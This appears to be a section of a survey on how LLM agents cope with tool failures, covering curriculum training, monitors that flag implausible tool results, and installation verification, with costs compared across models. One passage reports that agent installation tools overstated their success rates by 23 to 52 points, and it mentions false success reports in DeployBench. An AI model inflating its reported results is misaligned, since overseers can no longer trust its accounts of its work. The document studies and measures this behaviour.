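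Too many tool failures during training can hurt learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated occasional failures but got worse when 10% of calls failed, because it completed too few tasks to learn from. Chen, Cai and colleagues avoid this by adding disturbances only as the model learns to cope with them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same gradual approach to train a large model.

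### Checking results as they arrive

The remedies so far mostly help once an agent or its software has recognised an error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) addresses silent failures by adding a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from normal runs. One rule might be that a price is always positive. If the shop's stock service returned a price of −$20, the monitor would leave the result in place but attach a note, which the agent may ignore, that names the broken rule and lists other tools to try.

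On ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, the notes raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 tasks with the notes, up from 5 without them. The notes still helped when the DeepSeek models had more room to reason.

The improvement seems to have come from the list of tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list but kept the warning, agents did no better than without a note, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A precise diagnosis was no better than a general warning, although the test could have missed a moderate difference. These results fit those of Hell or High Water, where agents had trouble finding another way to do the task even when they knew the first had failed.

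A monitor can find only the kinds of fault its rules cover. The monitor detected about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. It caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured data, such as a number or date, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. The notes did not raise the success rate on these tasks, about two-thirds of which the agents completed anyway. In runs with no fault, false alarms were rare, and the notes appeared to rescue as many runs as they harmed.

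SetupX checks the finished installation instead of each result. One model looks for evidence that the installation is broken, and a second tests each reported fault before giving a verdict. By this standard, three specialised installation tools overstated their success rates by 23 to 52 percentage points. One judged 90% of installations successful, but only 38% passed. Such a check could catch many of the false reports of success seen in DeployBench, but the agent can act on the result only if the check runs before the agent stops.

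### Costs and stronger models

Few of these remedies have results for models near the frontier:

| Study | Remedy | Strongest models tested | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | Better next steps in error messages | GPT-6 Astra | Rewriting the messages, or a very cheap filter |
| Woo and colleagues | Advice in a new message | Llama-3.3-70B | A short note, with no extra model call |
| Gumaan | Description in place of the failed call | SmolLM2-1.7B | None, as the conversation gets slightly shorter |
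| Zhou and colleagues | Records of earlier repairs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model calls to select and assess records |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Training and matching | AM-Thinking V1 | Training on 50,000 runs, and about one more step per task for Gemma-3-12B |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Notes on suspicious results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max | 7% more per run |

Panthi and Abdelfattah compared the monitor's notes with a separate model that reviewed every tool call before it ran. The reviewer raised success by 3.75 points, compared with 15 points for the notes, and was far more expensive, increasing costs by 498%. They had to adapt the reviewer from another study, so a better-tuned version might do more.

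Only Xu and Wu tested a model from the newest generation, GPT-6 Astra, which gained more from their remedies than any other model they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 also installed 92 projects with SetupX's records, at more than ten times the cost of Qwen3.5-plus. But Zhou and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6 without the records, so it is unclear whether the records helped.

Stronger models may gain less from advice about simple errors. In Chen and colleagues' retail tests, the same guidance added 16.8 points for Qwen3-4B but only 6 for Qwen3-8B. The monitor's notes, however, raised success more for the stronger model, by 25 points for Qwen 3.7 Max compared with 15 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Without the notes, Qwen 3.7 Max had completed only 5 of its 80 tasks.
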